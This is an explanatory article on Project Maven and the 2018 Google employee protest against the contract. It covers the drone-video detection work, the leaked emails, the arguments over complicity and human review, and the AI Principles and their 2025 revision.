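# Google employees' 2018 protest against Project Maven

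## What Project Maven was and what Google was hired to do

Project Maven is a United States Department of Defense programme that applies machine learning, which builds software by training it on examples, to military intelligence. The department founded it in April 2017 as the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and its first task was to find objects in drone video. Google joined as a subcontractor that September. Its employees found out early in 2018, and several thousand signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work. About a dozen resigned, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract.

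The dispute was about facts as well as principle. Google said its part of the work was small, built on free software and unconnected with attacks, but many employees did not believe this. Most of the evidence about these claims came out later, in leaked emails and a history of the programme published in 2026.

### More video than analysts could watch

By 2017 the Pentagon had spent tens of billions of dollars on surveillance drones and their cameras, but had given far less thought to who would watch the footage. Allen (2017), a defence analyst writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, reported that a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of the data from one drone. Much of the job was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide. Nobody looked at most of the footage. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg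 reporter who wrote the 2026 history *Project Maven*, said in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) that the military sometimes analysed as little as 4 percent of what it collected.

Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer who later ran Maven day to day, had the idea of giving this work to software. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts how Cukor won over Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense. Work asked for a demonstration, so one of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Work was impressed. His founding memo of 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), told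 the new team to start with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), to supply software for "object detection, classification, and alerts", and to fit it into existing military systems in 90-day sprints.

Cukor explained the aim to an industry audience that summer, in remarks the Pentagon published as *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

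### From labelled images to marks on a screen

Object detection software finds and labels things such as vehicles or people in an image. To build it, people first go through stills from the video and record what each one shows and where. Allen reported that Maven's labellers had marked more than 150,000 images by December 2017 and that the team wanted a million by the end of January. The software needs many labelled images because the same truck looks different from another height or angle, at a lower resolution, or in a crowded street.

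Engineers then train a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers, on the labelled images. For each image, the training software compares the network's guess with the human label and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next guess closer. Repeating this many times takes a lot of computing power on graphics processors, which the Pentagon's ordinary systems lacked, so Maven had to build its own clusters.

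A trained network can process images that no one has labelled. It searches the video frame by frame, marks the location of any match and names the class of object. Cukor said the immediate focus was on 38 classes, chosen for the fight against ISIS. The Pentagon did not publish the list, and The Intercept (2019) was still asking what was on it a year after the first press reports. A later Department of Defense budget document gives three examples of what Maven detected: "person, vehicle, and weapon".

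The last step is human review, in which an analyst looks at the mark and decides what the object is and what to do about it. This step catches false detections better than missed ones. An analyst can dismiss a mark on an empty patch of ground, but if the software misses a person, there is no mark to review, and an analyst who has come to rely on the marks may not look there.

Models also perform worse in places that look different from their training images. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

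### Early results

The team met its deadline and put its first algorithms into use in December 2017. Within weeks, Allen wrote that the project's success was "frankly incredible" and reported strong praise from intelligence users.

Manson's account, from interviews years later, is much less flattering. One of the first sites was an airbase in Somalia. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would attract less attention. The special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. The model judged each frame separately, so it might detect a man in one and miss him in the next, making his mark blink on and off many times a second. The software also marked far too much, sometimes wrongly, labelling clouds as flying school buses. A contractor with experience of drone analysis then sat with the operators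 and helped them adjust the display, including whether a mark should be an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. They began to find some use for the software. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, Kraus reports from the book that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

Manson's version deserves more weight than Allen's on this point, since she spoke to people who had used the software and Allen was judging a system a few weeks old. "More than half wrong" means only that most marks were false alarms. It doesn't measure how many real people and vehicles the software missed.

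The software's effect on the people under the drones is even harder to establish. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, compared the two years before Maven reached Somalia with the two years after. According to its figures, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum count of civilian deaths from 25 to 79. Most of the increase in deaths follows from the larger number of strikes; deaths per strike rose by about a third. President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before, the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and operators unplugged the software at the start, so the figures cannot establish that Maven caused the rise. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) uses the Airwars data to conclude only that there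 is no evidence the software reduced civilian harm, which the figures do support.

### Google's subcontract

Cukor wanted Google from the beginning. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor first tried DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, but got no reply. He also tried Google Brain, an in-house research group, without success. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, was looking for customers and took the job. Cukor hoped it would provide the detection algorithms and a map display, similar to Google Earth, on which soldiers could see what the algorithms had found.

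Google won an 18-month contract for the work in September 2017, The Intercept (2018) reported. The contract was with ECS Federal, a Virginia technology contractor, rather than the Pentagon. The fullest record of the arrangement is a chain of internal emails from that month, published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, told colleagues that the award followed a five-month race among "AI heavyweights". Another executive wrote that Amazon had competed for the work. Black wrote that the ECS contract barred press releases without mutual consent, and that the Defense Department would not mention Google without the company's approval.

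According to an internal timeline also leaked to The Intercept, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, visited a Google laboratory in October 2017 and met 50 members of the team. Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reports, from other leaked emails, that at least 10 employees worked on the project; the larger number may include people who worked on it only part-time. On 27 October a group from Google Cloud went to Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the product and begin testing it in June 2018. The engineers wrote that the core technology would remain "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking" of certain objects, and that they were considering harder uses that the customer had raised. Unlike detection, tracking requires the software to follow the same car or person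 from frame to frame.

If Google's first testers were to start in mid-2018, the models that operators disconnected in Somalia in the winter of 2017 were probably another supplier's. Kraus reports that Google's algorithms later supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019.

Google gave reporters a less detailed description in March 2018. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, quotes a spokesperson who described the project as a pilot to provide "open source TensorFlow APIs" for recognising objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's free software library for building machine-learning systems, and an API is the set of commands programmers use to work with such a library. The spokesperson said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

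Every part of this statement may be true, but it leaves out most of the job. Anyone could download TensorFlow for free, but the Pentagon lacked a detector trained on its own footage and the engineers to build it, test it with analysts at an airbase and improve the screen they worked at. Google also had larger plans. According to Quartz, other leaked emails described a "Google-earth-like" tool for watching an entire city, in which a user could click on a building and see everything associated with it. This is close to the map display that Cukor had wanted.

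"Non-offensive" is the part of the statement most open to dispute. It is accurate if one considers only the software's immediate output, which is a mark on a video. Allen likewise wrote that the Pentagon had picked drone footage to avoid the harder ethical questions, since a count of cars has few consequences. But he also pointed out that the same footage can help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. Simonite (2018) reported in *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google* that, by May 2018, algorithms trained under Maven were helping to identify potential ISIS targets. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. It is not clear how much of this anyone told Google.

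### What the contract was worth

Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told a staff meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. The previous September, Black had put the total deal at $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Either sum was trivial for a company of Google's size, but the gap mattered because Greene had cited the contract's small size to reassure staff.

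Black's next line was "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." This looks like a forecast for the entire programme, shared among all its suppliers, because "spend" that is "budgeted" sounds like the customer's money. The Pentagon's budgets support this reading. Allen put Maven's initial cost at about $70 million, the programme received another $100 million in April 2018, and the department's budget for the 2020 fiscal year had $221 million for Maven as a whole. The Intercept, however, took the line to mean that Google expected its own revenue to rise from $15 million to $250 million a year, and other outlets repeated this. Black was plainly telling her colleagues that there was a lot of money to compete for, but she did not say how much of it Google would get.

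Some reports also attributed the figures to the wrong person. WinBuzzer (2018), for example, credited the line about the total deal to Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud. Li was on the email chain, but Black wrote the figures.

Maven was a $15 million job, but it could also help Google compete for a far larger Pentagon contract by speeding up its security certification. Black wrote that the programme was "directly related" to a memo of hers, dated 13 September, about the Pentagon's rapid move to cloud computing. The memo did not leak, but The Intercept inferred that she meant the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, which the Pentagon had announced on 12 September. JEDI was a plan to move much of the military's data to a commercial cloud provider under a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The link is speculation, as VentureBeat (2018) noted,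 but the dates fit, and so does another remark in the same email. Black wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's security certification, which she considered "priceless". Big federal contracts often require a supplier to hold certificates for handling sensitive data, and Amazon and Microsoft had some that Google did not (BNN Bloomberg, 2018).

An email quoted by SiliconANGLE (2018) shows that Li was pleased at the prospect of winning Maven, but once the deal was done she warned colleagues that it was "red meat to the media". She wrote that she did not know what would happen if the press took up the theme that Google was secretly building AI weapons, after Google Cloud had spent a year presenting itself as the company making AI available to everyone. In these messages she worried about the company's image, and the published extracts do not show what she thought of the work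 itself. Black argued that the deal would "eventually get out" and that Google should therefore announce it on its own terms, but Google made no announcement.

### How the staff found out

The news came out from inside the company about five months later. Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer, drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post, according to an account published by the AI Now Institute, a research group. At the end of February 2018, information about the project also circulated on an internal mailing list, and employees across the company began to discuss it. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to choose people to kill. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research Group, thought that if the company could do such work without internal dissent, it "would have crossed a significant line".

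Conger and Cameron broke the story on the technology site Gizmodo on 6 March. Their sources said some colleagues were outraged, while others were more concerned with the general ethical questions the project raised. The Pentagon would not confirm what Google was doing, or whether it was the only company involved. Later the same day, The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* also named ECS Federal and described the purpose more bluntly, as helping analysts interpret drone images so that the military could better target its bombing of the Islamic State.

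## What the employees asked for, and the arguments on each side

Google employees put their objections in a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported in the New York Times on 4 April 2018 that the letter was circulating inside the company. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the employees wrote. They asked Pichai to cancel Project Maven immediately, and to draft, publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". The first demand concerned one small subcontract, but the second would have bound the company indefinitely, and the employees did not define "warfare technology".

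More than 3,100 people had signed the letter by early April, including dozens of senior engineers. Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 signatures in mid-May, and The Christian Science Monitor's *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift* reported more than 4,000 that August. The magazine Jacobin gave the highest figure, nearly 5,000, in a June summary relayed by the mailing list Nexa (2018). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees that spring, so the signatories made up about 3.6 percent of the staff in April, 4.7 percent in May, and less than 6 percent even by Jacobin's count. Those who didn't sign did not necessarily support the contract, since many people who dislike a decision won't sign a letter to the chief executive opposing it.

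### From a mark on a video to an air strike

Google's main defence was that its part of Maven was "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes", according to The Hustle's *Google employees petition to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. Diane Greene had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that the military was the customer and that "once it's delivered it could easily be used to assist in these tasks", as quoted in The Nation's *How Tech Workers Are Fighting Back Against Collusion With ICE*.

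The two sides largely agreed about what the software did but disagreed about where an attack begins. For Google, it began when someone chose a target or fired, and the company was right by that definition. The Center for Public Integrity, whose reporters spoke to people familiar with the partly classified programme, found that the algorithms did not select targets or order strikes. But the same sources said the software helped analysts narrow their focus to potential targets. The military's own vocabulary supports the employees, because targeting has three parts, "find; fix; finish" (Cullen 2026, *Rules of engagement*), and Maven's whole job was to find things.

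Still, the employees' premise is broad. Drone footage can lead to a strike, but soldiers can also use it to warn a convoy of an ambush or to see that there are children in a house. A former Google employee told the Center for Public Integrity that colleagues heard the word "drones" and moved "pretty quickly" to targeted killing. Cancelling the contract is justified only if attacks are a foreseeable and substantial part of what the customer will do with the software. It was reasonable to expect that of a programme that began with the bombing campaign against the Islamic State.

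### What a supplier answers for

The employees wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties" (reproduced in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). This is too strong as a general rule, because people don't blame a carmaker when a robber escapes in one of its cars. Google's position was different because it knew who the customer was and was adapting the product to that customer's footage.

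Cullen, who writes on international law, gives a further reason to include the designers. She argues that a commander's policy on acceptable targets cannot be separated from the design of the tools, because designers as well as users choose the settings on an AI-supported weapon. In object detection, for example, someone must decide how confident the software has to be before it marks a shape as a person. Lowering that threshold produces more false alarms but leaves fewer people unmarked, so an engineer who sets it helps to decide which mistakes the analyst will see.

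Gizmodo raised a problem for the protesters' case. If Google was only supplying open-source software, the military could go on using it after Google left. This is a good reason to doubt that leaving would change much, but it doesn't excuse helping, just as a getaway driver is not excused because another driver was available. The argument also leaves out Google's engineers, whose help the Pentagon could not get by downloading the software.

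A more serious reply is that refusing to help may also lead to deaths. A Google spokesperson said in April 2018 that the technology "is intended to save lives". If better detection prevents mistaken strikes, people who block it bear some responsibility for those mistakes. One member of the Maven team made this accusation after a US drone strike, which did not involve Maven, killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Kraus quotes him as saying that the ten would have lived if nobody had delayed the effort to put AI on drone feeds.

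The Kabul case does not support such a confident claim. The operators saw the car clearly but were wrong about who was driving it and why, and labeling it "vehicle" would not have corrected them. Software that drew attention to bystanders might have helped, but Google's contract had ended two years earlier and other companies had been doing the work since.

A Google engineer who had opposed Maven told Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus answers that AI can spot civilians whom people miss, but that more efficient targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes, so the net effect is unclear. Cullen concludes from Manson's book that the Maven team mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and paid little attention to reducing civilian deaths.

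### Why Google in particular

The employees thought Google had special reasons to stay out. They wrote that the contract would place it alongside Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics, and would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". They appealed to the company's history and its motto, "Don't Be Evil". They also anticipated the reply that Microsoft and Amazon did similar work, and answered that this fact "doesn't make this any less risky for Google" (extract in Common Dreams, 2018).

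The argument about reputation fails if customers and recruits turn out not to mind. The appeal to users' trust is more fundamental. People in nearly every country give Google their email, photographs and location data, and they don't do it to strengthen one country's armed forces. But this applies equally to Microsoft and any other firm that holds such data.

In its petition *Tech should not be in the business of war* (2018), the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of employees across the industry, called on Google to break the contract and on IBM, Microsoft and Amazon to stay out of such work. It also called for binding ethical standards for the use of AI. The petition opened on 19 April and passed 100 signatures the next day. *Tech workers revolt* (Eaves, 2018) reported 199 signatures on 30 April, and the petition closed on 1 June with 332, very few for an appeal to a whole industry.

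General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, took the opposite side from the employees and criticized Google after it decided to leave Maven. In November 2018 he said he had "a hard time with companies" that worked hard to enter the Chinese market, shared intellectual property there, and then did not want to work for the US military. He spoke about Google again at a Senate hearing the following March, in an exchange that Senator Hawley's office published as *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China's Military* (2019). Dunford first agreed that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, then said "direct" might be the better word. He did not name a project. Google's best-known project for China at the time was Dragonfly, a prototype search engine that would comply with Chinese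 censorship. Pichai told Congress the company had no plans to launch it.

Dunford's underlying argument was that the American system had allowed these companies to thrive, so they owed something to its defence. This is a fair challenge to an executive who seeks the Chinese government's favour but tells the Pentagon that the company is globally neutral. It is a weaker answer to the employees, who had not asked for business in China and many of whom later protested against Dragonfly as well. Google could also have removed the inconsistency by leaving China.

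### A map, a server and a rescue

Eaves observed during the protest that the definition of a weapon, and so of a weapons manufacturer, had become "murkier" as civilian and military technology merged. The employees' phrase "warfare technology" is hard to apply for the same reason.

If warfare technology means anything that helps in war, it includes email, TensorFlow and the ordinary online maps that soldiers can use to plan a raid, and Google would have to close to avoid building it. A narrower definition would cover only what a company builds or adapts for military operations. This would exclude public maps but include the map display that Drew Cukor wanted from Google.

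The narrower reading fails for cloud servers. The servers Google would rent to the Pentagon are much the same as those it rents to a retailer, and nobody needs to adapt them for combat. Yet according to The Hustle, the Pentagon's chief management officer said the JEDI cloud contract was designed to "increase lethality and readiness". A rule that forbids a small detection project but permits JEDI would be strange, because the cloud could contribute far more to military operations.

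Search and rescue is the hardest case, because software that finds a person on a flooded roof works in the same way as software that finds a gunman. When the Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, the first major initiative was to use AI to organise the response to natural disasters, which the Center for Public Integrity called "politically shrewd". Rescue can also involve violence. Kraus recounts that Cukor gave some of Maven's suppliers a book about the rescue of Yazidi women abducted by the Islamic State, because he believed better intelligence might have made a US rescue mission possible. That mission would probably have involved killing the captors.

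A supplier could judge the rescue software by its purpose and allow it until the customer uses it for something else, but the supplier would have to be able to find out about the other use. Manson told Hendrix that no company can see everything the military does with its tools on classified networks. Google employees opposing a new Pentagon deal in 2026 cited this problem. They wrote that only refusing all classified work could guarantee that Google was not associated with harms that might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", Quartz (2026) reported. Refusing all classified work is much easier to enforce than a ban on "warfare technology", but it would also exclude a classified rescue.

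### The researchers' letter

In mid-May 2018, outside researchers joined the campaign with ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is a group of scholars who campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Lucy Suchman, Lilly Irani and Peter Asaro wrote the letter. About 90 academics had signed when it appeared, more than 700 within days, and 1,179 by 25 June. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, many anthropologists and sociologists, and one person who listed the Defense Intelligence Agency as an employer.

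The researchers asked Google to end its Maven contract and to commit not to develop military technologies or let the military use the personal data Google had collected. They also asked the company to pledge not to be involved in autonomous weapons and to support efforts to ban them.

The researchers' most important addition to the employees' case concerned signature strikes, which are attacks on unidentified people chosen for their pattern of behaviour. Even if the software correctly labels six men and two trucks, an analyst may wrongly conclude that the men are fighters, and the strike may kill the wrong people. The researchers pointed to the practice of classing all adult males as militants, and argued that more accurate image analysis could not solve such problems. This is a good answer to the claim that better detection saves lives. However, they did not show that Maven's output had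 contributed to any signature strike. They inferred Google's involvement from what its customer was known to do.

The researchers were concerned about the "possible integration" of Google's records of personal data with military surveillance. Asaro wrote in *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped* that the AI supplied to Maven was "potentially" built in part on users' data. Neither text gives evidence that this happened. The leaked emails and Manson's account, as reported, concern the Pentagon's own drone footage. They give no sign that user data entered Maven, but they do not rule it out. Outsiders have had little chance to check because the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

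### How human review has changed

The researchers also predicted that as commanders came to see the algorithms as reliable, it would be "tempting to attenuate or even remove human review". The Pentagon already planned to install image analysis on drones, including armed ones, and they thought it was "just a short step" from there to drones that killed without supervision.

Much of this has come true. Manson told Hendrix that the designers of the Maven Smart System, the platform through which the US military now uses Maven, had counted six points in their decision-making cycle that involved people. With the platform, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. Her information dates from 2023 and 2024. One officer told her about agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue,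 who expanded Maven's early support for Ukraine, agreed that it was a weapons system and said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

People still make the final decision to strike with Maven, eight years after the researchers thought humans would soon be removed from that decision. Manson reports that AI targeting is built into at least two secret systems outside the Maven platform, one in the air and one in the water, that could find, select and kill targets entirely on their own. They are intended for the defence of Taiwan, and she does not report that anyone has used them to kill autonomously.

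The researchers were also only partly right about the cause. They expected people to give up control gradually as they came to trust the software. But Robert Work, Maven's founder, told Manson that for him AI had always been about the pursuit of autonomy, and she found that the team had been trying to put AI on drones from the beginning. She called the campaigners' concerns "well-founded".

"Human review" therefore described Maven accurately in 2018 but was a weak assurance about its future. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which allows a person to merely supervise. The officer's remark shows how hard it is to know what review involves in practice. Someone who accepts three suggestions in a row may have checked each one and found it good, or may have stopped checking. Manson says that telling the difference would require the military to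 disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to confirm a target.

### The resignations

Gizmodo reported in mid-May that about a dozen employees had resigned in protest, in the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision. Jacobin wrote of "dozens", but Gizmodo's reporters had interviewed several of those leaving and learned the contents of an internal document in which many had explained their decisions.

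Some employees thought people, not algorithms, should do sensitive and potentially lethal work. Others thought Google should do no military work at all. Several complained about how the company had handled the dispute. Managers had promised an update on an ethics policy within weeks, but it had not appeared. Greene and others held sessions with speakers for and against Maven, but one departing employee was "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns.

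Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference and the company's difficulties over diversity added to employees' grievances over Maven. One employee realised that they could no longer recommend Google to anyone in good faith, and asked themselves why they were still there.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, later said in an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026, a reporter with the same surname) that people working on general-purpose technology had not necessarily expected to be working for a defence contractor. Google's engineers had accepted jobs at a search and advertising company, whereas an engineer who joins Raytheon knows what the company makes.

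### How typical the protesters were

Two years later, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked people with AI skills at American companies how they felt about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reported that 38 percent felt positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative, so refusing all military work was a minority position even among AI specialists.

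The answers changed when the researchers described particular contracts. They randomly assigned each person one hypothetical project. Of the 21 people given a project that used machine learning to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, 18 were willing to work on it. Of the 19 given an augmented-reality headset to make US soldiers more effective in battle, only 8 were willing. The most common response to the battlefield projects was to avoid working on them, and very few people considered resigning or protesting in public. The Google protesters seem to have been more unusual in protesting than in objecting to the work.

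These numbers are rough. The researchers emailed about 4,000 people and only 160 replied, and those who didn't reply may have held different views. A larger survey by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, drew 1,178 replies from software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, although its response rate was even lower. Nearly 90 percent thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, according to ExecutiveGov, yet at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two surveys, notes that RAND's respondents were troubled both by AI that kills without supervision and by AI that recommends lethal force but leaves the decision to a person.

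## What Google conceded, and what became of its promise

### Diane Greene and the end of the contract

Diane Greene joined Google in 2015 to build its business with corporate customers. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), she made government contracts central to her strategy for the cloud division. Federal agencies spend heavily on computing and were starting to move to rented servers, a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. In March 2018, the month the press discovered Maven, Greene and her deputies were promoting a new security approval that almost 80 percent of government cloud contracts required.

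Greene also had to defend Maven to the staff. Meyer (2018), in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury*, cites a Defense One account of a town hall in April where she said Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until they were in place. She said she was sorry the company had signed the contract without them. Some employees left the meeting still worried about JEDI, the much larger Pentagon cloud contract.

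On Friday 1 June, Greene announced at the cloud division's weekly meeting that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". She reminded staff that the contract had always been for 18 months and would end in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). People at the meeting told Gizmodo she also said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now, because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces Gizmodo's report.

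The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately. Google instead chose not to renew it, so its engineers would keep working on Maven for another nine months. (Some reports give the end of 2019 as the end date, but March 2019 fits an 18-month contract awarded in September 2017.) A week later, Greene (2018) defended this choice in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, telling customers that Google Cloud "honors its contracts" and would meet its obligations to the Pentagon. The Intercept reported that on 1 June executives also made no promise to turn down other military AI contracts.

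In November, Greene announced that she would leave in January 2019, before the contract expired. She said she had planned to stay two years and had stayed a third (Vanian, 2018, *Google Cloud CEO Diane Greene Is Stepping Down*). She kept her seat on Alphabet's board.

### What moved the company

Greene blamed the backlash as a whole, and it is hard to tell which part of it mattered most. The signatories were a small minority, and a company of Google's size can easily replace a dozen people who resign. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped to head off a rebellion, and that many of its top AI researchers feared Maven was a first step towards using AI in advanced weapons. These researchers may have mattered more, because Google would have struggled to replace them. The employees' letter had also warned that Maven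 would make recruiting harder, but the reports of the decision give no figures on hiring.

Leaks added to the pressure. The emails showing that Google expected $15 million from Maven, not the $9 million Greene had mentioned, came out on 31 May, the day before her announcement. They may not have prompted the announcement, since Google had been working on its principles for weeks. But the leaks had changed how managers dealt with staff. On 8 June Greene admitted in an internal email, seen by Bloomberg, that she had given the wrong figure. She had not corrected it sooner because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle".

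Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's, according to four current and former employees who spoke to Bloomberg. National security agencies often want this separation before they will put sensitive data on a supplier's machines. One source said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature; another said the group had only managed to reduce its scope. The sources described the boycott as a catalyst for the wider protest. Google declined to comment, so the account rests on these anonymous sources.

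Bloomberg noted that the feature was not very difficult and that Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. But the boycott also threatened Google's chances of winning bigger contracts such as JEDI, which it valued far more than Maven. Maven had appealed to Google partly because it would help the company qualify for those contracts. If it was instead making engineers refuse the work they required, Google had reason to drop it on commercial grounds alone. This is probably the best explanation of the decision, and it fits Greene's remark that Google had taken the job when it was pursuing military work more aggressively.

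### The AI Principles

On 7 June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, which set out seven objectives and four kinds of application the company would not pursue. Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm and those whose purpose contravened international law and human rights.

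The employees had wanted a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google's rule was narrower because it concerned injury rather than war. Software that schedules bomber maintenance, for example, is useful in war but does not directly injure anyone. Google also said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. This made clear that rescue software was allowed, which the employees' wording had not done.

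The employees had also asked for a permanent and enforceable rule. Google called its principles "concrete standards" that would govern its business decisions, but in the document it named no one outside management who could enforce them, and it expressed "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". The document did not mention contractors.

"Principal purpose" is open to interpretation because many military technologies have several purposes. A map that soldiers use mainly for navigation can also guide an air strike. The words "or implementation" make the rule stricter, since they could cover a product designed for harmless uses that a customer uses mainly for attacks. But Google could apply them only if it knew what the customer was doing. "Directly facilitate" raises the same question as the dispute over Maven: how many steps can separate the software from the injury before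 the help stops being direct?

Maven would probably have passed Google's AI principles. Since people reviewed the software's marks and decided whether to attack, Google could call its contribution indirect. The employees argued that finding a target is part of attacking it, which would make the contribution direct. Under its last objective, Google also promised to consider how easily a technology could be adapted to a harmful use and whether the company was building a custom product. Both factors counted against Maven, but Google had promised only to weigh them. The surveillance clause also did little to rule Maven out, because Google did not say which international norms applied to drones filming a war zone.

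Google's own conduct suggests that it did not think the weapons clause covered its Maven work. Greene wrote that the company would complete the work in a way "consistent with our AI principles". If the clause had covered it, continuing for another nine months would have been a breach. Google may have planned to narrow the work, but Greene did not say so.

Campaigners still welcomed the pledge, among them Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and is quoted in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). Castelino thought it unclear whether the principles would prevent another Maven. Irina Raicu, an ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), asked what responsibility a developer keeps for a product with both civilian and military uses after releasing it. Greene's answer was that Google could not control all later uses of its technology.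 That is true, but Google can choose its customers and write the terms of its contracts.

### The JEDI withdrawal

Google's first public test of the rule came four months later, on 8 October 2018, when it announced that it would not compete for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. Bids were due within days. A spokesperson gave two reasons, quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*: Google "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", and parts of the contract were "out of scope with our current government certifications". According to Fortune (2018), Google also disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to a single company.

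Google's lack of certificates for part of the JEDI contract might have been enough to rule it out, since the contract couldn't be divided, though later accounts often credit the principles alone for its withdrawal. The single-winner format also made the ethical problem worse. With several suppliers, Google could have taken the healthcare records and left the combat systems to someone else. *Google Withdraws Plans to Bid for DoD's JEDI Cloud Contract* (Edwards, 2018) reports that Aileen Black, the sales executive from the leaked Maven emails, said Google would keep seeking Pentagon cloud work and was "heavily pursuing" contracts with several suppliers. The withdrawal shows that the principles had some influence when Google was already unlikely to win, but not that Google would have given up a contract it expected to win.

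In 2021 the Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which it intended to divide among several companies, and Google sought a share. Michael Brown, head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told a conference that Google's leaders had been "caught flat-footed" in 2018 and suggested that they were now better prepared for a protest (Fortune, 2021). Google later won part of the contract, which was worth up to $9 billion.

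### The clauses disappear

Google removed the weapons and surveillance clauses on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, then head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, announced the change in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. According to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), they described "global competition" for leadership in AI within an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead its development.

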